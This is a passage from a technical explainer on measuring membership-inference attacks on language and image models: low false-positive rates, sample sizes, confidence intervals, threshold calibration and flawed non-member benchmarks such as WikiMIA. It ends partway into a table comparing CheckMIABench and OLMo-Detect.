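These advantages matter when each experiment takes a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to test LiRA on pretrained models. They mainly reported AUC because TPR over a wide range of FPRs is harder to show compactly, though they also published ROC curves on logarithmic axes. In one set of experiments, they repeated the attack 16 times at each model size with different random seeds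 and found that the TPR varied more between runs at lower FPRs.

LiRA beat random guessing on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, but its AUC ranged only from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. The attack is still much better at the top of its ranking than a reader might expect from its AUC. In a test on a model with 140 million parameters, 713 of the 1,000 examples with the highest item scores were members.

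More training can also raise an attack's AUC while lowering its detection rate at low FPRs. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model of the same size for ten passes over its data, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Below a certain FPR, however, the attack caught a smaller share of the members after the later passes than after the earlier ones. An evaluator would therefore have to decide which FPRs matter before saying whether the extra training made the model leak more.

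A low-FPR result can depend on technical details of the attack that hardly affect AUC. RMIA, an alternative to LiRA, compares an example with a set of reference examples and scores it by the share of comparisons it wins. With 10,000 reference examples, the score can take only about 10,000 values, which limits how strict a threshold can be. Hayes and colleagues found that a larger reference set left RMIA's AUC almost unchanged but gave it useful TPRs at FPRs as low as one in a million.

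Another proposal is to calculate a separate AUC for each person in the training data. Jälkö and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Knolle and colleagues that does this with the two normal distributions LiRA uses:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's converted confidence when the training data includes the person's record ("in") and when it doesn't ("out"), and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The formula gives 0.76 for the invented easy photo and 0.998 for the invented hard one.

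This answers part of the objection to AUC, because an average over everyone no longer hides a few very exposed people. TPR at a low FPR can hide them too when researchers calculate it over all members. Jälkö and colleagues cite work by Aerni and colleagues in which the average TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 4%, but the TPR for a single example was 99.9%. However, AUC still averages over thresholds. The easy photo's AUC of 0.76 looks worrying, but at an FPR of 0.1% LiRA would detect it only 1.8% of the time, compared with 82% for the hard photo.

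The formula also tends to exaggerate vulnerability when all the shadow models are trained on data from the same limited pool. If each model uses half of the pool, the models are more alike than models trained on fresh data, and Jälkö and colleagues calculate that the estimated variance can be about half the true value. A true AUC of 0.70 would then appear as 0.77. Hayes and colleagues also trained each model on half of a fixed pool, so their figures may be somewhat too high. The size of the error depends on how much of the variation comes from the choice of training data rather than other randomness in training.

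Some researchers compromise by measuring the area under only the low-FPR part of the curve. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports this partial AUC alongside the TPR at low FPRs and argues that it is a more stable summary. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) measures the area up to an FPR of 5%. In its experiments, no attack was clearly best by full AUC, but one was best on every dataset at low FPRs. A survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), recommends reporting AUC together with the TPR at FPRs of 0.1% and 1%, if the test set is large enough to estimate them reliably.

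### Two attacks can flag different members

The TPR at a fixed FPR measures the share of members an attack finds, but two attacks with the same TPR may find different members. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA and two other strong attacks against the same CIFAR-10 classifier at the same FPR and found little overlap between the members each identified.

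The same attack can also find different members each time someone sets it up. Wang and colleagues built six versions of each attack that differed only in random choices, such as how they divided the data for the shadow models. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of members both found by the number at least one found. The average ratio was below 0.4 for every attack except the loss attack, which involves no randomness. At 0.4, two versions that each find 100 members share about 57.

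Different versions of the same attack often identify different members. At an FPR of 1% for each version, combining the versions of each of the three best attacks found about five times as many members as a single version did, although the combined FPR was also higher. For most attacks, fewer than 50 of the 15,000 members were found by every version at an FPR of 1%, and fewer than 10 at 0.1%. When Wang and colleagues kept only the examples that every version identified as members, the precision of LiRA and two other attacks rose above 95%, in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members at an initial FPR of 10%.

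Random choices in training the target model have a similar effect. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a language model on the same data in different orders and attacked each copy with the same reference models. The AUC was almost constant, at 0.752 ± 0.007. But at an FPR of 2%, 18.4% of the members were flagged in only about half the copies. At an FPR of 0.1%, such members accounted for about 15% of the correct flags.

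These findings weaken the link between a low FPR and attack A, which gives the right answer for the same people every time. An attack's TPR still shows how much a training method leaks on average. But someone who uses one run to decide which records to remove from the training data, or to tell a person that they are safe, will miss many of the people another run would expose. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) also found that the sets of examples flagged at very low FPRs changed greatly between runs. The ranking of examples by likelihood ratio was more stable, so it is a better guide to who is at risk, though the very top of the ranking still varied.

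### How low is low enough?

Researchers increasingly disagree about what counts as a low FPR. Carlini and colleagues used 0.001% and 0.1%. *BudgetLeak* (2025), which attacks language models that look up documents before they answer, keeps to 0.1%. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski make their main comparison at 1% but also report results at 0.1%, which they call "stringent". *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) uses 5% and calls that "stringent" too. Looser levels also appear outside work on language models. Wang and colleagues present most of their results on image classifiers at 10% and call that low.

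Jebreel and colleagues object that reporting at a fixed low FPR ignores the base rate, which matters more as the FPR rises. The table shows the highest precision any attack could reach if 10% of the examples were members and the attack caught them all.

| FPR | False positives per 100,000 non-members | Highest possible precision at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 99.1% |
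| 1% | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 69.0% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 52.6% |

At an FPR of 5%, nearly a third of the flags would be wrong even for an attack that never missed a member. Results at an FPR this high can still help researchers compare weak attacks, but they cannot support a claim that an attack identifies individuals. Real attacks fall well short of this best case. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that LiRA's precision often dropped substantially from near-perfect when at most 10% of the examples were members and the attacker had to set the threshold without access to the target's training data.

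One reason for the looser levels is the size of the test sets. Ilić and colleagues use 10,000 non-members for each test, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to ten false positives, and 0.001% would correspond to 0.1. Another reason is that attacks on pretrained language models are weak and would detect few members at very strict thresholds.

Fine-tuned models are easier to attack because developers usually train them on much less data, often for several passes. EZ-MIA, an attack by Ilić and colleagues, needs no shadow models. It compares the fine-tuned model with the original model, but only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. At each of these positions, it measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token. It then scores the text by dividing the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. The idea is that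 fine-tuning on a text makes its tokens more probable even where the model still guesses wrong.

Ilić and colleagues tested EZ-MIA against GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At an FPR of 1%, EZ-MIA detected 66.3% of the members, while SPV-MIA, the strongest earlier attack they tested, detected 17.5%. The fine-tuning method also matters. On a collection of news articles, EZ-MIA's TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 82.6% to 1.5%, barely above random guessing, when they fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

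EZ-MIA's AUC on WikiText was 0.98, which Ilić and colleagues call near-perfect. At an FPR of 0.1%, it caught 14.0% of the members, and SPV-MIA caught 1.8%. If 1% of the texts were members, the stricter threshold would raise EZ-MIA's precision from 40% to 59% but leave SPV-MIA's at about 15%, because SPV-MIA's TPR falls by almost exactly the same factor as its FPR. A stricter threshold makes an attack's flags more reliable only if the TPR falls by a smaller factor than the FPR, and a result at a single FPR cannot show whether it does.

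## How many non-members does a low rate need?

The false-positive rate in a test report is an estimate, because testers measure it on a sample of non-members. With n non-members, the smallest non-zero rate a test can produce is 1/n. On 1,000 non-members, one false positive gives a rate of 0.1% and none gives 0%, so testers cannot tell a true rate of 0.05% from one of 0.001%.

### When the detector flags nothing

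Suppose the true FPR is q and the tester draws n non-members independently. The number of flags then follows the binomial distribution, in which the chance of exactly x flags is

P(x) = n! / (x! (n − x)!) · qˣ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

For zero flags this reduces to (1 − q)ⁿ. A detector with a true FPR of 2% has a 13% chance of flagging none of 100 non-members, so zero flags in 100 does not rule out an FPR of 2%. At 3% the chance falls just below 5%, the usual cut-off. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 for q gives the one-sided 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 2.95% for n = 100. Medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a small trial has had a particular side effect, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains.

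The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces in the medical literature to 1975. To support a claim that the FPR is below 0.1%, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 non-members, with none flagged.

A detector whose true FPR is only slightly below the claimed rate will usually fail this test. At a true FPR of 0.05%, it has a 22% chance of flagging none of 3,000 non-members. A tester who expects some false positives needs a larger sample, as the table shows.

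| Flags in the test | Non-members needed to show FPR < 1% | < 0.1% | < 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 17,000 | 170,000 |

All these figures assume that the non-members are independent. A sample of 3,000 passages from 30 books gives a less precise estimate of the false-positive rate than 3,000 passages from different books, because a detector that wrongly flags one passage of a book is likely to flag others from the same book.

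### When it flags a few

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the same reasoning to set both an upper and a lower limit. Suppose a detector flags 10 of 1,000 non-members. The upper limit, 1.83%, is the true rate at which 10 or fewer flags would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit, 0.48%, is the true rate at which 10 or more would. The true rate could therefore be about half the measured 1% or nearly twice it.

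Uncertainty in the FPR also makes precision uncertain. The detector in the earlier example, with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1%, had a precision of 34% when 1% of the examples were positive. If that FPR comes from 10 flags in 1,000 negatives, the precision could be from 22% to 51%, even if the TPR is exactly right.

A simpler formula, the Wald interval, takes the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, which gives 0.38% to 1.62% here. *Sample size determination for point-of-care COVID-19 diagnostic tests* reports the common criticism that Wald intervals contain the true value less often than they should. With zero flags, the formula fails and gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

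*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) derives a planning rule from the Wald formula. To estimate an FPR of p to within a fraction r of its value, a tester needs about 4/(r²p) non-members. The expected number of false positives is then about 4/r², whatever the target rate. That is 16 false positives for a margin of about 50%, 64 for 25% and 400 for 10%. At an FPR of 0.1%, these margins require about 16,000, 64,000 and 400,000 non-members. At 0.001%, even the 50% margin requires about 1.6 million.

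### The threshold has an error of its own

Membership-inference papers usually fix the FPR and report the TPR. *DIME* (2026), which studies attacks on image generators, defines the TPR at 1% FPR as the highest TPR at any threshold that flags at most 1% of the non-members in the test set. The FPR is then about 1% by construction, and the sampling error affects the threshold instead. With 1,000 non-members, the eleven highest non-member scores determine the threshold.

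Statistical theory gives the likely size of this error. For any detector whose scores have no ties, the share of the non-member population that scores higher than a randomly drawn non-member is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m non-member scores, its true FPR is the r-th smallest of m such random shares, which follows a Beta(r, m + 1 − r) distribution. Both *FARE* (2026), on catching companies that secretly swap their image generators, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) derive this result. With 10,000 non-members and a target of 0.1%, *FARE* puts the true FPR between 0.048% and 0.171% in 95% of cases. With 1,000 non-members and a target of 1%, the range is about 0.5% to 1.7%.

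This error also affects the TPR, because a threshold that is too loose by chance catches more members too. Rounding adds to the error. In the tests of *ImpMIA*, an FPR of 0.01% allowed two false positives among 25,000 non-members and five among 55,000, and the attack's TPR was higher on the larger set. Adding non-members can raise the highest non-member score but never lower it, so an FPR of 0% is a stricter standard on a larger set, although *ImpMIA* treats results at 0% as unaffected by the number of non-members and its own were stable. By the rule of three, zero false positives supports an FPR below 0.012% on 25,000 non-members and below 0.0055% on 55,000.

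### Is a TPR of 2.5% better than chance?

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on five sizes of the Pythia language model, with texts used before a chosen point in training as members and texts used after it as non-members. The highest of the 30 TPRs at 1% FPR was 2.5%, for the MoPe attack on the smallest model (70 million parameters). MoPe scores a text by how much its loss changes when the attacker adds small random noise to the model's weights. Wang and colleagues describe the result as 2.5 times the random baseline and note that the advantage shrinks on larger models. The attack's AUC on the same model was 0.487, about one standard error below chance.

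The sample size is more informative than an AUC near 0.5, which doesn't establish whether an attack works, as attack A in the previous section shows. Each test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so MoPe flagged 25 members and about 10 non-members.

Suppose that MoPe's scores carry no information about membership. Ranking the 2,000 texts by score is then the same as shuffling them. If the threshold is the loosest that flags ten non-members, the flagged members are those ranked above the eleventh non-member. At least 25 members come before the eleventh non-member exactly when the first 35 texts include at least 25 members. The chance of that is

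Σ (k = 25 to 35) C(1000, k) · C(1000, 35 − k) / C(2000, 35) ≈ 0.8%,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

If the threshold's true false-positive rate were exactly 1%, the probability of flagging 25 or more of 1,000 members by chance would be about 0.004%, almost 200 times smaller than the probability that accounts for error in the threshold.

MoPe's result on the smallest model is the highest of 30, so its 0.8% chance is less notable than it would be if this were the only test. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck would be 21%. The tests overlap, since an attack that uses the text's compressed size scored a TPR of 1.6% on all five models, but the chance cannot exceed 24% however they overlap. To pass a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% cut-off by the number of tests, MoPe would have needed to flag 29 members.

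The other results also look like chance. Random scores would give an average TPR of about 1.1% with this threshold rule, and the 30 reported TPRs average 1.13%. MoPe's TPRs on the four larger models were 1.5%, 1.4%, 1.5% and 0.6%. These results are consistent with MoPe being unable to detect members here, though they don't rule out a small ability. Rerunning MoPe on the smallest model with 10,000 new members and 10,000 new non-members would probably settle whether it can, since random scores would then rarely give a TPR above 1.4%. The benchmark gives standard errors for AUC but not for TPR, where they matter more.

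Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, proposed a similar significance test for staff who decide whether researchers may release a model trained on confidential data. They ran LiRA on about 73,600 combinations of dataset, algorithm and settings. The TPR was significantly better than random selection in 451 cases at the looser of two low FPRs and in 97 at the stricter one. Many of the datasets were small (the smallest held 583 patient records), so a low FPR corresponds to at most a handful of non-members.

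Preen and Smith's printed formula omits a factor, the probability that the text right after the last flagged one is a non-member. The omission makes results look more significant than they are, and for MoPe it would produce a negative probability. The correct number of significant results is therefore probably even lower than they report, but finding no significant result on so few records is weak evidence that a model is safe.

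### Pooling scores to save compute

To measure the FPR for one example, a tester needs many models that were not trained on it, because each model gives only one score for it. By the rule of three, supporting an FPR of 0.1% would take about 3,000 such models. Since each shadow model is usually trained on half the data, the tester would have to train about 6,000.

Testers avoid this by pooling the scores of many examples under many models and drawing a single ROC curve. A hundred examples and 64 models give 3,200 non-member scores. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the FPR and TPR on the pooled curve are the averages of each example's rates, which can differ widely, as the easy and hard photos showed.

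Jälkö and colleagues used 4,096 shadow models to measure the TPR of each example at its own FPR of 1%, and compared the average with pooled estimates on census records and CIFAR-10 images. The pooled estimates were too high in every setting. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because a single threshold on the likelihood ratio allows more false positives on the examples where they gain the most true positives, which raises the average TPR. The pooled figure is a fair measure of how many members an attacker can find with a fixed total of false positives, but it overstates how exposed the average person is when the attacker must keep the FPR low for each person.

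Jälkö and colleagues correct this before pooling. For each example, they take the model's converted confidence, subtract the mean for models that did not train on the example, and divide by those models' standard deviation. They also reverse the sign if training on the example lowers the confidence. If the scores are roughly normal, non-member scores then have the same distribution for every example, so one threshold gives every example the same FPR. With this correction, the pooled TPR from 64 models came close to the 4,096-model average.

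When every training set is drawn from the same limited pool, the measured variance between models is too low and needs a separate correction. If each training set contains N of the N₊ examples in the pool, the measured variance is only about 1 − N/N₊ of the true value, so dividing it by this factor corrects the bias.

The simple correction can be too large, because some variation comes from random choices in training that are unrelated to the pool. On the census data, it tended to make the estimated AUC too low when N was a large share of the pool. A more careful version involves training models at two ratios of N to N₊ to separate the two sources of variance. Jälkö and colleagues recommend always applying at least the simple correction, standardizing scores before pooling them, and using the more careful version if compute allows.

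Pooling also tends to make binomial confidence intervals too narrow. These intervals treat the 3,200 scores in the example as independent tests, but the scores come from only 64 models, and one unusual model affects all the scores it produces.

### Setting the threshold in advance

A tester who picks the threshold on the test set learns how well the attack can separate those members from those non-members. An attacker has to fix the threshold first, using other data, and accept whatever FPR results. A tester who does the same measures how well the attack works under that constraint, and also gets an independent measurement of the FPR.

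Berlin set thresholds for a credit-card fraud detector using 59,706 legitimate transactions, then measured the FPR on another 139,315. The threshold set for a 0.1% FPR flagged 0.1005% of the new transactions. The one set for 0.01% flagged 13 of them, or 0.0093%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.0050% to 0.0160%.

Even with a separate calibration set, a false-positive guarantee can apply either to the average over calibration sets or to the particular threshold in use. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) calibrates its attack on held-out non-members and proves that the chance of flagging a non-member is at most the chosen level. For a level of 0.1%, 999 calibration non-members are enough for a guarantee of this kind, because a new non-member is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking and so has a 0.1% chance of scoring highest.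 This guarantee holds only on average, and 37% of the thresholds set this way have a true FPR above 0.1%.

Being 95% confident that the particular threshold in use has an FPR of at most 0.1% takes 2,995 non-members, the same number as for a test with no false positives. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) makes this calculation for factory inspection, where a claim about a 1% FPR needs at least 299 normal items and a calibration set of 150 gives only 78% confidence.

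Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer, in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, applied the distinction to LiRA. They trained 256 models for each set-up and used each in turn as the target. The usual evaluation sets the threshold from the target's own scores on known members and non-members, which an outside attacker would not have. Their alternative uses the median of the thresholds for the other 255 models. The first training set-up in the table copies the original LiRA experiments, the second adds stronger measures against overfitting, and the third also starts from a model pretrained on ImageNet images. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%.

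The results below are for CIFAR-10 at a target FPR of 0.001%, with thresholds from the other models. Each figure is an average over targets, and the FPR column also gives the standard deviation.

| Training | TPR | FPR achieved | Precision at 10% base rate | Precision at 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original experiments | 3.99% | 0.002% ± 0.003 | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Less overfitting | 0.22% | 0.033% ± 0.466 | 90.9% | 66.5% |
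| Less overfitting, pretrained | 0.08% | 0.017% ± 0.045 | 70.8% | 49.1% |

When thresholds were set on the target model, the FPR was 0% and the precision 100% in every row. Jebreel and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the threshold to the target model, but the sample size alone would produce it. Each target model has about 25,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to a quarter of an image. Only thresholds that flag no non-members can meet that rate, and an attack with no false positives has 100% precision.

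The small sample also explains the first row. A threshold equal to the highest of 25,000 non-member scores has a median true FPR of 0.0028%, so an achieved rate of 0.002% is about what sampling error would produce.

In the second row, the standard deviation is 14 times the mean of 0.033%, which suggests that an outlier raised the mean. A single target with an FPR of about 7.5%, with the other 255 near 0.003%, would give almost exactly these figures. In the third row, the spread is too small for one outlier to explain the mean, so the thresholds seem to have transferred poorly to many targets.

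The precision figures are also sensitive to individual false positives. A target with no false positives counts as 100% precise at any base rate. In the second row, a single false positive lowers a typical target's precision to 36% when 1% of examples are members. The 66.5% is therefore an average of very different values, each based on a handful of false positives or none.

Results at a target FPR of 0.1%, or about 25 false positives, are easier to interpret. For the original training method, the achieved FPR was 0.101% ± 0.022, and sampling error alone would give a spread of about 0.020. With pretraining and less overfitting, it was 0.112% ± 0.056. Precision at a 10% base rate still fell from 91.9% to 37.3%, mostly because the better training cut the TPR from 10.2% to 0.56%. The borrowed thresholds contributed far less, since that TPR would give a precision of only 38% even at an FPR of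 exactly 0.1%.

Jebreel and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated LiRA's effectiveness and recommend setting thresholds on shadow models. Shadow-model thresholds suit an evaluation of what an outsider could do. However, the study tested only small and medium-sized classifiers and gave the attacker data from the same source as the target model's training data. A developer auditing its own model knows which examples are members, so it can set the threshold on one half of the non-members and measure the FPR on the other.

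## Which non-members should the rate be measured on?

A false-positive rate is an average over the non-members in a test. It holds only for non-members of the same kinds, in the same proportions. If a share w₁ of the non-members belongs to one kind, a share w₂ to another, and so on, then

FPR = w₁·FPR₁ + w₂·FPR₂ + …,

where FPR₁ is the rate on non-members of the first kind. A test that leaves out one kind gives it a weight of zero, however often the detector would flag it. Adding more non-members of the kinds already in the test makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the weights.

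Researchers who test attacks on image classifiers usually avoid this problem by splitting a collection at random before training. Developers of large language models rarely set aside a random sample, and many don't disclose their training data. Evaluators therefore have to find non-members afterwards, and they often choose text that is too new for the model to have trained on.

### Telling old articles from new ones

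WikiMIA, a 2023 benchmark, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. For a model trained between those dates, the non-member labels are certain because the pages didn't exist yet. But a detector can separate the two groups by age, without learning anything from the model.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested two methods on WikiMIA that use only the text. The first is a rule that finds every date in a text and guesses "member" if the latest one is before 2023. At an FPR of 5%, it caught 52.3% of the members. The best published attack, Min-K%++, caught 43.2% using the probabilities the model gives to the tokens it found least likely. The second method is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. Trained on 80% of the labelled texts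 and tested on the rest, it caught 94.7% of the members at the same FPR.

The date rule and the bag-of-words classifier are blind baselines. They guess membership from the text alone, so they flag old articles equally often whether or not a model trained on them. If the non-members were Wikipedia pages from before 2017, the bag-of-words classifier's FPR would equal its TPR, 94.7%. If half the non-members were old pages and half were new ones, the FPR would be about 50%. To find out whether a model trained on a 2015 essay, an author needs the FPR for essays from around 2015 that the model was not trained on, and WikiMIA has no non-members of that age.

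Because the bag-of-words classifier does so well on WikiMIA with no information about the model, the benchmark can't show how much of Min-K%++'s 43.2% reflects membership. The comparison doesn't show that Min-K%++ detects only dates, and the classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which Min-K%++ does not do.

### Seven more datasets

Das and colleagues found the same weakness in every dataset they examined. The table compares the best published attack with the blind classifier on the same measure.

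| Dataset | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages from before 2017 | Pages from after the start of 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorized | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia text from before March 2020 | Articles from after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
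| Temporal arXiv | Research papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions from the web | Captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
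| Gutenberg | Old books put online before February 2019 | Old books put online later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the margins are tiny, such as 0.799 against 0.796 on Temporal Wiki. Das and colleagues also had to rebuild the last two arXiv datasets and the Gutenberg dataset from published descriptions, so those comparisons don't use identical texts. But a blind classifier would do no better than chance on a fair dataset, so a dataset can be unsuitable even if the blind classifier doesn't beat the membership-inference attack.

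Several of these datasets were meant to remove the difference in age between members and non-members. The first arXiv comparison used non-members from the month just after the training data ended. Das and colleagues guessed "member" for any paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later, which identified 10.6% of the members with no false positives. The later version used members from only February 2023, the month before the non-members. Even so, the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to contain "GPT-4", which was released in March, or "iccvfinalcopy", which relates to a conference with a March deadline.

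Differences in how researchers collect the two groups can also reveal membership. The Gutenberg dataset has members and non-members from the same period, 1850 to 1910, but Project Gutenberg had changed the preface it adds to each book. Links to the web version changed from ending in ".htm" to ending in ".html". A blind classifier that looked for such short strings in the first 1,000 characters identified 55.1% of the members at an FPR of 1%. Using only the text of the books, it still identified 16.6%.

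LAION-MI shows why matching members and non-members on average isn't enough. Its captions were selected so that a classifier could not easily tell the two groups apart. However, the non-member captions came from a translation program that never outputs certain characters, such as the non-breaking space. That character appears in 0.3% of the members and in none of the non-members. Such a rare difference hardly affects AUC, but it matters at a low FPR.

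### Deduplication and unclear labels

Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models whose developers randomly split the data into training and held-out sets. Examples include models trained on the Pile, a large text collection with an official held-out set, and models from the DataComp projects, which trained on random samples of a larger web collection. If the developers filtered their training sample, evaluators must apply the same filter to the non-members.

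Even after a random split, members and non-members can differ if developers later remove duplicates from only one group. Wang and colleagues, who built the *CheckMIABench* benchmark, describe this problem in the Pythia models, some of which were trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, while the held-out set kept its duplicates. MIMIR, another benchmark, tries to fix this by deleting held-out texts that overlap heavily with the training data, but this creates a new difference between the groups.

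Suppose that a collection is split in half at random. A text that occurs k times is a non-member only if all k copies land in the held-out half, which happens with probability (½)ᵏ. All k copies then remain, so the expected number of non-member copies is k(½)ᵏ. Otherwise the text is a member and deduplication leaves one copy, so the expected number of member copies is 1 − (½)ᵏ. For k = 1, both numbers are 0.5. For k = 2, the text has 0.75 member copies and 0.5 non-member copies on average. For k = 10, the numbers are 0.999 and 0.0098, so the text is about 100 times as common among the members. A blind classifier can therefore do well by recognizing text that people often copy, such as licence notices. Wang and colleagues cite work by Meeus and colleagues in which a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on parts of MIMIR. They recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection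 before splitting it, which only the model's developers can do.

Overlap also makes the labels unclear. MIMIR discards a held-out text only if more than 80% of its 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens) also occur in the training data. A 500-word text has 488 such runs, so 390 of them could be in the training data and the text would still count as a non-member. If an attack flags it, the test records a false positive, even though the model was trained on most of the text. Such errors tend to make an attack look worse than it is, while a difference in age can make it look better.

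### Splitting the data at a checkpoint

*CheckMIABench* avoids these problems by using the order in which a model saw its training data.

1. Wang and colleagues choose a model with public training data, a known training order and saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from partway through training. For Pythia, the developers had cut the text into examples of equal size, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest.
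2. They pick a checkpoint from before the model has finished its first pass through the data. For Pythia this is step 97,000, more than 95% of the way through.
3. They draw members at random from the examples before that point and non-members from the examples after it. Because the order is random, the two groups differ only by chance.
4. They run the attacks on the checkpoint, which has not yet trained on the non-members.
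5. They check the split with blind classifiers, using word counts and three other ways of representing the text.

The blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, with a standard error of about 0.013, so the split passed the check. The six published attacks did no better on the five Pythia models, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above 0.5. The one TPR that stood out, MoPe's 2.5%, was also consistent with chance given the number of tests.

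These tests could have missed a small effect, such as a true AUC of 0.52. They also don't cover stronger attacks such as LiRA, because training the reference models takes too much computation for the benchmark. LiRA beat chance in the experiments of Hayes and colleagues. The tested attacks might also work on some parts of the Pile, such as code, even if they fail on average.

Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, found a similar collapse for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. When members and non-members came from the same distribution, every published attack had an AUC of about 0.51. Gomez attributes this to the amount of training data. Many attacks on CLIP measure how similar the model's representations of an image and its caption are. The expected difference in this similarity between members and non-members shrinks in proportion to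 T/N, where T is the number of passes through the data and N is the number of examples. As the training set grew, the AUC of one such attack fell from 0.94 to 0.51. So even when members and non-members come from the same distribution, an attack can work on a small model trained on little data and fail on a large model trained on much more.

The checkpoint method requires information that most companies don't publish, and it tests an intermediate version of the model, because the finished model has trained on the non-members too. A long document can also be split across several training examples, so a non-member may continue a text whose beginning is a member.

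### Matching members to non-members

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, wanted to test finished models and later phases of training as well. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models with public data for all three phases: pre-training on a huge amount of text, mid-training on a smaller and better selection, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions. They built a separate test for each of nine sources of data, in these steps:

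1. They collected candidate non-members from the same source as the training data, either from held-out files or from text that the developers had not used.
2. In three sources, the developers had kept only text above a quality threshold. Shi and colleagues took non-members from just below the threshold and members from just above it. For web pages, where a classifier gives each page a quality score, the averages were 0.01809 and 0.01811.
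3. They discarded every candidate non-member with 20% or more of its 13-grams in the training data. The remaining non-members shared 5.3% of their 13-grams with it on average.
4. They searched the training data for an equally large group of members with nearly the same total length and the closest possible match in vocabulary and dates.
5. They checked each source with a blind bag-of-words classifier, whose AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52.

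The search in step 4 minimizes the quantity

JSD + (|μ_M − μ_N| + |σ_M − σ_N|) / σ_N.

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often each token occurs in the two groups. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the groups have no tokens in common. The second term applies only to sources with dates, and its μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the dates of the members (M) and non-members (N). The program starts with a random selection of members and tries ten million swaps. It keeps swaps that improve the match and occasionally keeps one that makes it worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre selection.

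Shi and colleagues tested 18 attacks on four OLMo 2 models. Two attacks had the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, Zlib, is among the oldest and simplest. It compares the model's loss on a text with the text's compressed size. At an FPR of 5%, it detected 28% of members.

They also built a deliberately mismatched version for seven of the nine sources, keeping the same non-members but replacing the members with a random sample of the training data of the same size and length. Every attack's AUC changed significantly on at least three sources. The largest change was a rise of 0.42, on mathematical web pages. The AUC of the simple loss attack rose by 0.29 there and that of Zlib fell by 0.31, so a mismatch can make an attack look much better or much worse.

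Both versions use the same model and non-members, so an attack with fixed settings has the same FPR at any threshold in both. The changes in AUC come entirely from the members. A test can therefore have a correct FPR for its non-members and still be misleading about how well the attack separates them from members.

### Why do the two benchmarks disagree?

| | *CheckMIABench* (Pythia tests) | *OLMo-Detect* |
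|---|---|---|
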